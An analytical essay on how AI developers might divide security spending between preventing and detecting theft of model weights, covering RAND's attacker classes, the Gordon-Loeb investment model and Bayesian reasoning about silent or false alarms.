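# Prevention or Detection: How AI Developers Should Spend Against Model Theft They May Never Notice

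## Weight theft and the two ways to spend against it

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers set during training. To produce them, the developer feeds a very large body of data through a network, adjusts billions of numerical settings step by step, and saves the final values to a file. Security engineers use "exfiltration" to mean moving such a file out of the owner's systems without permission.

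A developer can spend against weight theft in two broad ways. Prevention lowers the chance that an intruder reaches and copies the weights, while detection raises the chance that someone notices the intrusion, during it or afterwards. Both draw on the same budget and often the same engineers. Choosing between them is unusually hard because a capable thief may leave no evidence.

### Why a copy is enough

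*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US policy research institute RAND, makes the case for guarding weights in particular. Building a frontier model takes data, research skill and a great deal of computing power. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

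Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the cost of training it. According to RAND, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are old now, but a thief today would still pay only the running costs. The thief also escapes the developer's usage rules, since nobody at the developer sees what the copy does. The thief may gain research secrets as well, because access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

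Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and in use, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. Any evidence lies in side effects, such as a login at an odd hour, an entry in an access log or a spike in outgoing traffic, and an intruder with enough control of the machines can avoid or erase some of these. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. Someone can pass on an algorithmic idea in conversation, but a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to monitor or prevent.

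### Why a state would keep quiet

A state that has copied a company's weights has several reasons to keep the theft secret. If the state disclosed it, the developer would look for the way in, and once that was closed the state would lose access to the next model, which may be worth more than the current one. Disclosure could also expose techniques that the state uses elsewhere. RAND notes that an attacker who uses a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, risks losing it for other operations. Publishing the weights would also give them to every other country. The state can get most of the benefit in private by running its copy on its own machines for research or intelligence work.

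These arguments rest on incentives, and they have exceptions. A criminal may want to sell the weights. A state might release a model to wreck a competitor's revenue, or let a friendly company serve it to customers under another name.

There is little direct evidence of how often victims never learn of an attack. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their testimony shows that the public record is badly incomplete, but not how many victims never knew, because the experts could have learned of the attacks from either the victims or the attacking side. RAND also writes that most "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled intruders who stay in a network long term, last for years before discovery. But the study it cites is about how long zero-day vulnerabilities last, not how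 long intruders stay.

RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Copies of Meta's model in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024 both appeared online. RAND's count would not have included a copy kept inside a government data centre. Developers take the possibility of state theft seriously enough to recruit people to counter it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

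### Recognising a stolen model

If the thief releases the model or sells access to it, the developer may be able to recognise it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview and proposal, divides the methods into two families, watermarks and fingerprints. With a watermark, the owner builds an identifiable feature into the model beforehand, such as an odd response that appears only under a specific condition. This takes extra training and can make the model slightly worse. A fingerprint needs no preparation, because the owner measures something distinctive about the existing model and looks for the same thing in the suspect model.

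How much the owner can measure depends on what the thief exposes. If the weights appear online, the owner can compare them directly with its own, which is how *SELF* (2025) works. If the suspect model is available only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send questions and get answers, the owner can examine only the answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) deals with that harder case. It also states that the fingerprint in any such test must survive whatever further training or compression the thief applies, and must not appear in independently trained models.

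Existing methods struggle to meet both requirements at once. *SELF* reports that REEF, a leading earlier method, often flagged unrelated models as copies. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which builds its fingerprint from how a model refuses requests, identified the origins of 76 derivative models with high accuracy. Yet *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) still described some fingerprints as too sensitive to changes in the model and others as too likely to match unrelated models. Its own method compares how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, so it needs access to the suspect model's internals.

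A state lab that wanted to disguise a stolen model would probably make it harder to recognize than the derivatives in these tests. The larger limit is that fingerprinting doesn't help if the owner never gets to query the stolen model. Even when fingerprinting works, it identifies the model only after it has been copied.

### Distillation is a different problem

Much of the public argument about AI theft in 2026 has been about distillation, in which someone sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander".

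Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), followed in September with a detailed advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, starting no later than the end of 2024. The allegation concerns outputs, not stolen weights, though press coverage can give the impression that weights were taken. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), for example, described foreign entities "cracking into" US networks to extract models.

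The difference matters for a security budget in two ways. A distilled model is an imitation, and by Kratsios's own account it does not reproduce the full capabilities of the original, whereas a copy of the weights is the original. Distillation also leaves records with the victim, because every question and answer passes through the developer's servers. Anthropic could count 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication. The companies behind such accounts may hide behind proxies, so the developer can be unsure who was asking, but it still has the logs. After a careful theft of weights there may be nothing to count. (RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack vectors, because its scope takes in mimicry of the weights as well as copying.)

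### Four ways an attempt can end

Suppose someone tries to steal the weights. There are four possible endings:

- Blocked: the intruder never gets in far enough to threaten the weights.
- Noticed in time: the intruder gets in, but the developer notices and stops the copying before it is complete.
- Noticed too late: the copy is already out when the developer learns of the intrusion.
- Never noticed: the copy is out and the developer carries on as before.

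A developer that discovers a theft too late to stop it can still find the security flaw, protect its next model and warn its government. It would do none of this if it believed its weights were safe.

Prevention determines how many attempts fall under the first ending. The outcome of the rest depends partly on the detection rate, *d*, which is the probability that an intrusion sets off an alarm. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability of an alarm when there was no intrusion. A high *f* can let a theft go unnoticed even when the detector works, because analysts who have chased a hundred false alarms may dismiss a real one.

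Response is what the developer does once it believes an alarm: cutting connections, isolating machines, cancelling credentials. Speed matters as much as sensitivity here. Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion, and the developer can save the weights only if dwell time plus the time it takes to respond is shorter than the time the thief needs to find and copy them. (Published dwell times cover only the intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.)

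The table uses invented numbers to show which ending each kind of spending changes. In the first row, prevention blocks 60 of 100 attempts, *d* is 50%, staff act on every real alarm, and one alarm in five comes early enough to stop the copying. Each later row changes only one of those numbers.

| | Blocked | Noticed in time | Noticed too late | Never noticed | Total thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
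| Starting point | 60 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| More prevention: 70 blocked | 70 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| More detection: *d* rises to 75% | 60 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Faster response: two alarms in five come in time | 60 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 32 |

The table does not rank the rows because they would cost different amounts in practice. It shows that extra detection mostly turns unnoticed thefts into thefts noticed too late, unless the alarms are also fast. Faster response stops some of the thefts that the developer would otherwise have noticed too late, but it has no effect on thefts that go unnoticed.

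The developer cannot see the last two columns of this table because it can count only the thefts it notices. Better detection raises the number of known thefts from 16 to 24, while the true number falls from 36 to 34. A board that judged its security team by known thefts would conclude that the new detectors had made things worse. More prevention and faster response each reduce known thefts to 12, but the true total is 27 with more prevention and 32 with faster response.

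The prevention row probably overstates the benefit of prevention, because it treats the ten extra blocked attempts as typical. Stronger prevention tends to stop clumsy intruders first, who are also the most likely to set off an alarm. If all ten would have set off alarms, the number of unnoticed thefts stays at 20.

Some controls fit more than one of these rows. RAND recommends hardware that caps how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. A cap can prevent theft by making copying impractically slow, and it also gives detectors more time to work. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems leaves an intruder fewer targets and the security team fewer places to watch. Even logging can prevent theft by deterring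 employees who know that the company monitors their use of the weights.

### Who the attackers are

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 operations. The table condenses these definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

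| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates (and, with fewer resources but inside access, insiders) | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

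The most capable countries can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. RAND is correspondingly cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* attempts to set out what it would require.

Leading developers appear to be some way below that. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If the rating is roughly right, a determined state has a good chance of getting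 past either company's preventive defenses, so it matters a good deal whether anyone would notice.

A developer can't tell from quiet logs whether its weights have been stolen. The logs could be quiet because no serious attacker has tried, because the defences stopped one without recording it, or because a state has already taken the weights undetected. The developer has to decide where to spend its next dollar without being able to distinguish the worst outcome from safety.

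## How much to spend in total: the Gordon-Loeb model

Before a developer can split a security budget between prevention and detection, it has to decide how big the budget should be. Much of the economic work on that question starts from the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which covers how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information. In the cases Gordon and Loeb studied, the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects.

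The rule has spread beyond academic economics. The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007) offers it as general advice. Ten years later, the Council of Better Business Bureaus recommended the model to small businesses, according to the school's *Lawrence A. Gordon Directory Page*. A company guarding model weights should be more careful with it. The 37% figure depends on how quickly spending reduces risk, which the company would have to guess for weights. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't react to the defences.

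### How the model works

The model has four ingredients:

- *v*, the vulnerability: the probability that an attack succeeds if the developer adds nothing to its existing security.
- *L*, the loss: the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. A $2 billion loss with an even chance of an attack gives *L* = $1 billion.
- *z*, the new spending.
- S(z, v), the breach function: the probability that an attack succeeds once the developer has spent *z*.

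With no new spending the expected loss is vL. Spending *z* lowers it to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is

(v − S(z, v))L − z.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about the breach function. The first is that a perfectly safe system stays safe, and the second is that zero spending leaves the vulnerability at *v*. The third, and most demanding, is that each extra dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the dollar before it, but enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes. The developer should therefore keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

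To get an actual figure, one has to choose a breach function. Gordon and Loeb tried two families, which they call class I and class II:

- Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β
- Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

In both, α measures how much security a dollar buys. In class I, β (at least 1) does too.

Class I with β = 1 is the easiest to solve. The net benefit is vL − vL/(αz + 1) − z. Its slope is zero where αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, which means αz + 1 = √(αvL). The best level of spending is therefore

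z\* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the developer should spend nothing.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let *v* = 0.4 and *L* = $1 billion, so the expected loss is $400 million, and let α = 0.05 per $1 million. The first $20 million of spending halves the chance of a breach from 40% to 20%, and halving it again takes another $40 million. The formula gives spending of about $69 million, or 17% of the expected loss. This lowers the chance of a breach to about 9% and leaves the developer $241 million better off on average than if it had spent nothing. Spending a further $20 million would reduce the expected loss by only about $16 million.

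The answer is sensitive to α, the hardest input to estimate. The table keeps *v* and *L* fixed and changes only the price of security.

| Cost of halving the breach probability (1/α) | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $26 million | 7% |
| $20 million | $69 million | 17% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 25% |
| $200 million | $83 million | 21% |
| $400 million | $0 | 0% |

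Low spending can be right either because security is so cheap that a small budget buys enough or because it is so expensive that no amount is worth buying.

The best budget grows roughly with the square root of *L*, so an error in *L* causes a proportionally smaller error in the budget. If *L* is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the best budget rises from $69 million to $263 million, a bit less than four times as much. Underestimating *L* is the more expensive mistake. A developer that budgets for $1 billion when *L* is actually $10 billion ends up about $418 million worse off than it needed to be, counting both spending and expected losses, while the opposite mistake costs it about $132 million. A developer that thinks both errors equally likely should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

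### The 37% ceiling

For class I with β = 1, the best budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. This maximum rises with β, to 30% at β = 2, and approaches 1/e (about 37%). Gordon and Loeb found the same 1/e limit for class II, even though the two formulas look unrelated. They left open whether the limit holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions.

It doesn't, as Willemson (2006) shows in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* with a counterexample in which a firm can eliminate a threat completely for a finite sum *b*. The breach probability is v(1 − z/b)^k until spending *z* reaches *b*, and zero after that. Suppose the expected loss is $400 million, eliminating the threat also costs $400 million, and *k* = 2. The best budget is then $200 million, half of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's assumptions strictly require *k* slightly above 2 and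 a breach probability that never quite reaches zero, but Willemson shows that the curve can meet both conditions with the best budget still arbitrarily close to half. If one also drops the requirement that the function's second derivative be continuous, *k* can fall towards 1 and the best budget approaches 100% of the expected loss. At *k* = 1.1, it can be 79%.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved a condition under which the ceiling does hold: the breach function must be log-convex in spending. In plain terms, each extra dollar must remove no larger a *percentage* of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof is short. Call the expected loss that remains at the best budget *R*. At that point the next dollar saves exactly one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction,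 so

R ≤ vL × e^(−z\*/R).

Writing *x* for z\*/R and multiplying both sides by *x* gives z\* ≤ vL × xe^(−x). Since xe^(−x) is at most 1/e, z\* is at most vL/e.

Lelarge also explains why log-convexity might be a reasonable assumption. Suppose security consists of independent layers, each letting through a fixed fraction of attacks. If the firm buys the best-value layers first, each later dollar reduces the remaining risk by a smaller percentage.

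Layers around model weights often aren't independent in this way. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account may get past several of them at once. Other protections are worth little until they are complete. Suppose a state can reach the weights by either of two routes and will use whichever is open. Closing one route achieves nothing, but closing both, for $500 million in total, cuts the breach probability from 0.9 to 0.1. If *L* is $1 billion, closing both reduces the expected loss by $800 million, so the developer should do so even though $500 million is 56% of its original expected loss. RAND's 38 attack vectors suggest that closing one route often leaves another open.

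Fixed costs can also push the best total above the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. If the developer in the earlier example had to pay $100 million for an isolated facility before any other spending had an effect, its best total would be $169 million, or 42% of the expected loss, and it would still be better off than if it spent nothing.

So 37% is a poor upper limit for a weight-security budget. It is also a poor target, because the best budget for many class I and class II functions is well below it.

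### When the attacker is almost sure to succeed

If the reported security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly right, *v* is close to 1 for a top-priority operation by a leading state. The results of the two classes differ most when *v* is close to 1. The table uses the same illustrative *L* and α as before.

| Vulnerability *v* | Best spending, class I (β = 1) | Best spending, class II |
|---|---|---|
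| 0.1 | $25 million | $21 million |
| 0.4 | $69 million | $63 million |
| 0.9 | $114 million | $295 million |
| 0.95 | $118 million | $347 million |
| 0.98 | $120 million | $0 |

Under class II, the best budget rises to nearly $350 million as *v* increases, then drops to zero. This happens because spending raises *v* to a higher power in the formula, which hardly shrinks a number very close to 1. At *v* = 0.98, the first $1 million of spending lowers the expected loss by only about $990,000, less than the amount spent, and each later million has a smaller effect.

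Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many people may know about the sale that no affordable amount of monitoring would keep it secret. They conclude that a firm may do better to concentrate on protecting moderately vulnerable information.

A developer that applied the class II formula to its weights would give up defending them against the most capable states and spend against criminals and lesser groups instead. That might be correct, but the formula is weak evidence for it. Gordon and Loeb chose the class partly because it is a simple counterexample to the idea that spending should always rise with vulnerability. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think any function in either class describes a real system. The worked example in a later practical guide, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), assumes instead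 that spending is generally more productive where vulnerability is greatest, because the easy fixes are still available.

The first dollars spent on protecting weights could plausibly bring high or low returns. A young company with loose access controls has plenty of easy fixes left, and these could matter even against a state. But a state with a stock of zero-days and recruited insiders might get past all the easy fixes. In that case the returns could be low at first and then rise, as with the two routes above. A developer that considered only whether its next million dollars was worth spending would then wrongly conclude that no amount was. Gordon and Loeb's assumptions rule out returns that rise in this way.

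The value of *v* depends on the attacker as well as the system. The same weights might have *v* = 0.98 against a top-priority state operation and *v* = 0.4 against a criminal gang. The Gordon-Loeb model covers only one threat, so a developer facing both would have to add up what a given dollar saves against each. Spending may pay for itself against the gang even if it seems pointless against the state.

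### An attacker who responds

Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that the probability of an attack stays fixed whatever the developer does. Austin Ebel and Debasis Mitra drop that assumption in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), which adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment. By one account, the Cold War model originated at RAND around 1951. Ebel and Mitra published a revised version of their paper in 2023 as *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*.

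The defender moves first and brings the chance that a single attempt succeeds down from *v* to *s*. The attacker observes *s* and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs *c*, and success is worth *G*. With *y* independent attempts the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − s)^y, so the attacker picks the *y* that maximises

G(1 − (1 − s)^y) − cy.

If *s* is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), no attempt is worth its cost, so the attacker doesn't try. When attempts are cheap relative to the prize, this threshold is roughly c/G. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reducing *s* to the threshold the "price of deterrence".

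They show that the defender's best choice is always to pay the full price of deterrence ("all in"), spend a smaller amount ("some"), or spend nothing ("none"). In one example, *L* and *G* are both $100,000, each attempt costs $10,000, and the breach function is class II. The defender should then go all in until *v* reaches about 0.80 and spend nothing above that.

Just below the switch, at *v* = 0.79, going all in costs about $90,000, while Gordon and Loeb's formula gives about $26,000 for the same inputs. The figures differ because the attacker in the newer model can keep trying, which makes partial measures much less effective than they appear. If the defender halves *s* from 0.8 to 0.4, Gordon and Loeb would count a saving of $40,000. In the newer model, the attacker responds by raising its effort from about 1.7 attempts to 3.2 (the model allows fractions), so the overall chance of a breach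 falls only from 94% to 80%. The improvement therefore saves about $13,000 but costs $31,000.

Ebel and Mitra conclude that the older model generally underestimates what a prudent defender should spend, and that the right amount can approach the entire potential loss. But the older model can also overestimate it. At *v* = 0.85 in this example, Gordon and Loeb's formula still gives about $20,000, while the defender who expects a response should spend nothing.

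Suppose a state values a copy of a model's weights at $10 billion and an attempt to steal them costs it $10 million, the upper budget for a standard operation on RAND's scale. To deter it, the developer must cut each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1%. Starting from *v* = 0.4 with α = 0.05 per $1 million, that costs about $131 million under class II, which is clearly worth spending if a theft would cost the developer $1 billion. Under class I with β = 1, the same target costs $8 billion, eight times what the developer stands to lose. The choice of breach function is close to a guess, but it changes the required spending sixtyfold.

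The attacker's cost per attempt matters nearly as much. Ebel and Mitra treat it as fixed, but a state that gets caught may lose a zero-day or an agent it wanted to use elsewhere. If good detection raised the expected cost of an attempt from $10 million to $100 million, the spending needed for deterrence under class I would fall from $8 billion to under $800 million. Detection may therefore help even when it recovers nothing from the theft.

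The Gordon-Loeb model fits state espionage imperfectly in other ways. It assumes that the attacker knows exactly how vulnerable the target is and learns nothing from failed attempts. It also assumes that both sides care only about average financial gains and losses, whereas a government that sees an AI model as a matter of national security may keep attacking after it no longer expects a profit.

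### What the model leaves out for weights

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets "or other circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic". They assume a risk-neutral firm, which treats a certain loss of $1 billion and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 billion as equally bad. Few boards would, because a $100 billion loss could end the company. Gordon and Loeb note that a risk-averse firm should spend more, but they don't work out how much. If the developer also counted losses that fall on outsiders, the total would rise by up to 37% of those losses, according to an extension that *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises.

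The model also covers a single period, so the firm cannot learn and adjust. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets the firm raise its spending when attacks arrive in bursts. In the paper's simulations, this does better than any constant rate of spending. The standard case has about 60 attacks a year and an average loss of $10,000 per breach, which is very different from a single theft worth billions. Its breach function uses parameters that match earlier work on synthetic data. More importantly, the firm in the model sees every attack, whether or not it succeeds. A developer facing stealthy attackers would assume it was safe in a year when it detected few attacks, and would let its defences run down.

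Detection has no separate role in any of these models. Gordon and Loeb count intrusion detection systems as security spending, but in their formula all spending works by lowering the probability of a breach, and a breach costs the same whether the developer notices it the next day or never. If an alarm stops the copying halfway, the developer can count that theft as prevented, so the formula fits well enough. But an alarm that comes after the copy is out has zero value in the formula, because it doesn't change the probability of a breach.

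That can't be right if the developer would then close the security hole before training its next model. Some later economic models do give detection its own budget. To use one of them, the developer needs to know what an alarm is worth, which depends first on how much it should trust an alarm or the absence of one.

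## What an alarm or a silence says about the chance of theft

A developer whose detectors have raised no alarm still needs to know how likely it is that someone stole the weights. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, using the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the prior *p*, which is the probability of theft it assumed before checking its detectors.

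Imagine 1,000 developers in the same position, with *p* = 20%, *d* = 50% and no false alarms. Thieves have copied the weights of 200 of them, and 100 of those 200 get an alarm. The other 100 hear nothing, and neither do the 800 that still have their secrets. So 100 of the 900 silent developers, or 11%, have lost their weights. In general, the probability of theft after silence is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

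The numerator is the chance of a theft that the detectors miss, and the denominator is the total chance of silence. With *d* = 90%, the chance of theft given silence is 2.4%. It reaches zero only if *d* is 100%. False alarms raise it slightly, from 11.1% to 11.6% when *d* = 50% and *f* = 5%.

The same rule is simpler when stated as odds. Silence multiplies the odds of theft by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). If *d* is 50% and there are no false alarms, silence halves the odds whatever the prior. Odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) become 1 to 8, and even odds become 1 to 2.

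Silence is evidence against theft only if *d* is higher than *f*. A thief who could suppress every alarm, including the false ones, would make silence more likely after a theft than without one. If a monitoring system normally produces thousands of alerts a day and suddenly produces none, either it has failed or someone has switched it off.

### Why more sensors and more time don't bring the risk to zero

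Adding more sensors can reduce the 11% chance of theft that remains when one sensor is silent. Five sensors that each catch half of all thefts, and whose misses are independent, would together miss one theft in 32. Silence from all five would leave a 0.8% chance of theft.

Sensors often miss the same thefts, though. A thief who takes over the system that collects the logs can blind every sensor that relies on it. Suppose a share *q* of thefts is invisible to every sensor. Even if the sensors catch all the others, the probability of theft after silence cannot fall below

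pq / (1 − p + pq).

For *p* = 20% and *q* = 30%, this floor is about 7%. Of the 1,000 developers, 60 have suffered an invisible theft and 800 have suffered none. No amount of silence can show which of these two groups a developer is in. In both columns of the table, each sensor on its own catches half of all thefts.

| Number of silent sensors | Chance of theft if misses are independent | Chance of theft if 30% of thefts are invisible to all |
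|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% |

Waiting longer doesn't lower this floor. If the developer searches for traces of a past theft every month with the same tools, a theft that those tools can't detect in January will still be undetectable in June. To lower the floor, the developer needs a different kind of sensor that can detect some of the 30%.

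Monitoring in practice can miss a large share of successful attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the security team of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks they examined. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the share precisely. The centre found those four another way, but the sample leaves out any attack it never discovered.

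A British water company had a much larger gap. *Fine of nearly 1m issued against South Staffordshire plc* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists monitoring only 5% of the IT environment among the company's failures. If that meant a 5% chance of noticing an intruder, silence would lower a 20% prior only to 19%, though an intruder who moves around is more likely to reach a monitored machine. The intrusion went undetected for 20 months, according to Help Net Security's *Poor security left hackers inside water company network for nearly two years* (2026), and the company found it only because IT performance problems prompted an internal investigation.

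Epidemiologists face the same problem when they decide whether a region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes their task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, tested a method for this on polio in Nigeria, where 23 months passed without a detection, starting in August 2014. Health workers were testing paralysed children and sampling wastewater, which together had an estimated 5–9% chance per month of detecting the virus if it was still circulating at a low level.

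If the monthly chance of detection is 7%, 23 months without a detection cut the odds of continued infection roughly fivefold, so a prior of 50% falls to 16%. The full model, which tracked each district separately, gave 15%. In July 2016 the virus reappeared in Borno state, and genetic analysis suggested that it had been circulating undetected for a long time. Conflict had made parts of the region inaccessible. Nightingale and colleagues note that inaccessibility can weaken both kinds of surveillance at once, and that a model that treats them as independent will then overstate the detection rate.

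An event with a 15% chance is not very surprising, so the outcome doesn't refute their model. It counts more against an earlier study they cite, which estimated a greater than 99% chance that any remaining virus would show up by the end of 2015.

### How the risk builds up over years of silence

The calculation so far covers one possible theft, but thieves can keep trying for as long as the developer holds valuable weights. Suppose the chance of a theft is 1% a month, and each theft has a single 50% chance of setting off an alarm. If there are no false alarms, the chance of a silent month is 99.5%, made up of a 99% chance of no theft and a 0.5% chance of an undetected one. After *n* silent months, the probability that no theft has happened is (0.99/0.995)^n. After two silent years, the chance that a theft has happened is about 11%, compared with 21% if the developer had no detector.

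| Years of silence | No detector | *d* = 50% | *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 21% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 45% | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 70% | 45% | 11% |

The detector slows the build-up of risk but doesn't stop it. These figures give the chance that a theft has happened at some point, not the damage still to come. A copy of a ten-year-old model may be worth very little, so it makes sense to do the calculation separately for each model that still matters.

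The risk changes differently over time if an intruder stays in the network, because the developer has a new chance to notice each month. Polio surveillance is similar, because an outbreak can be detected for as long as it lasts. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) estimated how confident one could be that Australia was free of polio if surveillance kept finding none. Confidence rose from 50% to 96.9% after five years, but only to 97.8% after 20 years, because travellers could bring the virus back at any time.

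They also derived that if the chance of a new infection is *r* per month and the chance of noticing an existing one is *s*, the probability of infection just before each month's results settles at r/s. For a network with a 1% monthly chance of a new intruder and a 10% monthly chance of noticing one already inside, that is 10%. Another silent month lowers it to about 9%, and the chance of a new intruder then raises it back to 10%.

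A long silence is therefore better evidence that no intruder is inside now than that nobody has ever taken a copy. Even the evidence against a current intruder is weak if the intruder is hard to detect. When Watkins and colleagues looked for a rarer infection, at one case per million people, the monthly chance of detection fell to 0.9%. At that rate, five years of silence raised confidence only from 50% to 56.5%.

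### Why most alarms are false

Now suppose the detector does go off. The monthly chance of theft is still 1% and *d* is still 50%, and *f* is 5% a month. Over 10,000 months there would be 100 thefts, which would set off 50 alarms. The 9,900 months without a theft would produce 495 false alarms. Only 50 of the 545 alarms, about 9%, would be real.

This developer would get an alarm roughly every 18 months, and about one in 11 alarms would be real. Raising *d* to 100% would increase the share of real alarms only to 17%. Cutting *f* to 0.5% would increase it to 50%, with *d* still at 50%.

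Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is how common intrusions are among everything the detector examines, and the fallacy is ignoring it when judging an alarm. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector examines the records in batches of ten, two of the day's 100,000 batches contain an intrusion.

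A detector with a perfect detection rate and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about two real alarms and one false alarm a day. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson reviewed test results for several detectors, and some had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target. He also cited research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

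The probability that a silent batch is harmless is close to 100% whatever the detection rate, mainly because nearly every batch is harmless to begin with. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in this probability. But with a 70% detection rate, a network with 100,000 batches a day would miss about 220 intrusions a year, even though the chance that any one silent batch hides an intrusion is only about six in a million.

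*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still describes the base-rate problem as a primary driver of alert fatigue. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues counted 115 million network alerts over four years, with daily counts ranging from 24,000 to 134,000. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks.

Many of the rest weren't errors by the detector. At least 27% came from real attacks that failed, and 49% from legitimate events that the system had matched correctly. The 115 million alerts also represent fewer separate incidents, because one incident can set off many alerts. In one attack, an intruder who had taken over a database server set off 1,069 alerts of a single type.

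Alarms may be more reliable around a developer's weights than on an open research network. If only a few machines can read the weights and those machines almost never send large files out, there is less innocent activity to mistake for theft. Restricting access, which is usually a form of prevention, can therefore also make an alarm stronger evidence of theft.

### Following up an alarm

An alarm that is 9% likely to be real doesn't prove a theft, but it is still too serious to ignore. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding.

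Each alarm multiplies the odds of theft by d/f, which is 10 in this example. A second, independent alarm would raise the probability from 9% to 50%, and a third to 91%. But a single innocent event, such as an unusually large backup, can set off several sensors, and then the extra alarms add little evidence of theft. Waiting for more alarms also gives a thief more time to finish copying.

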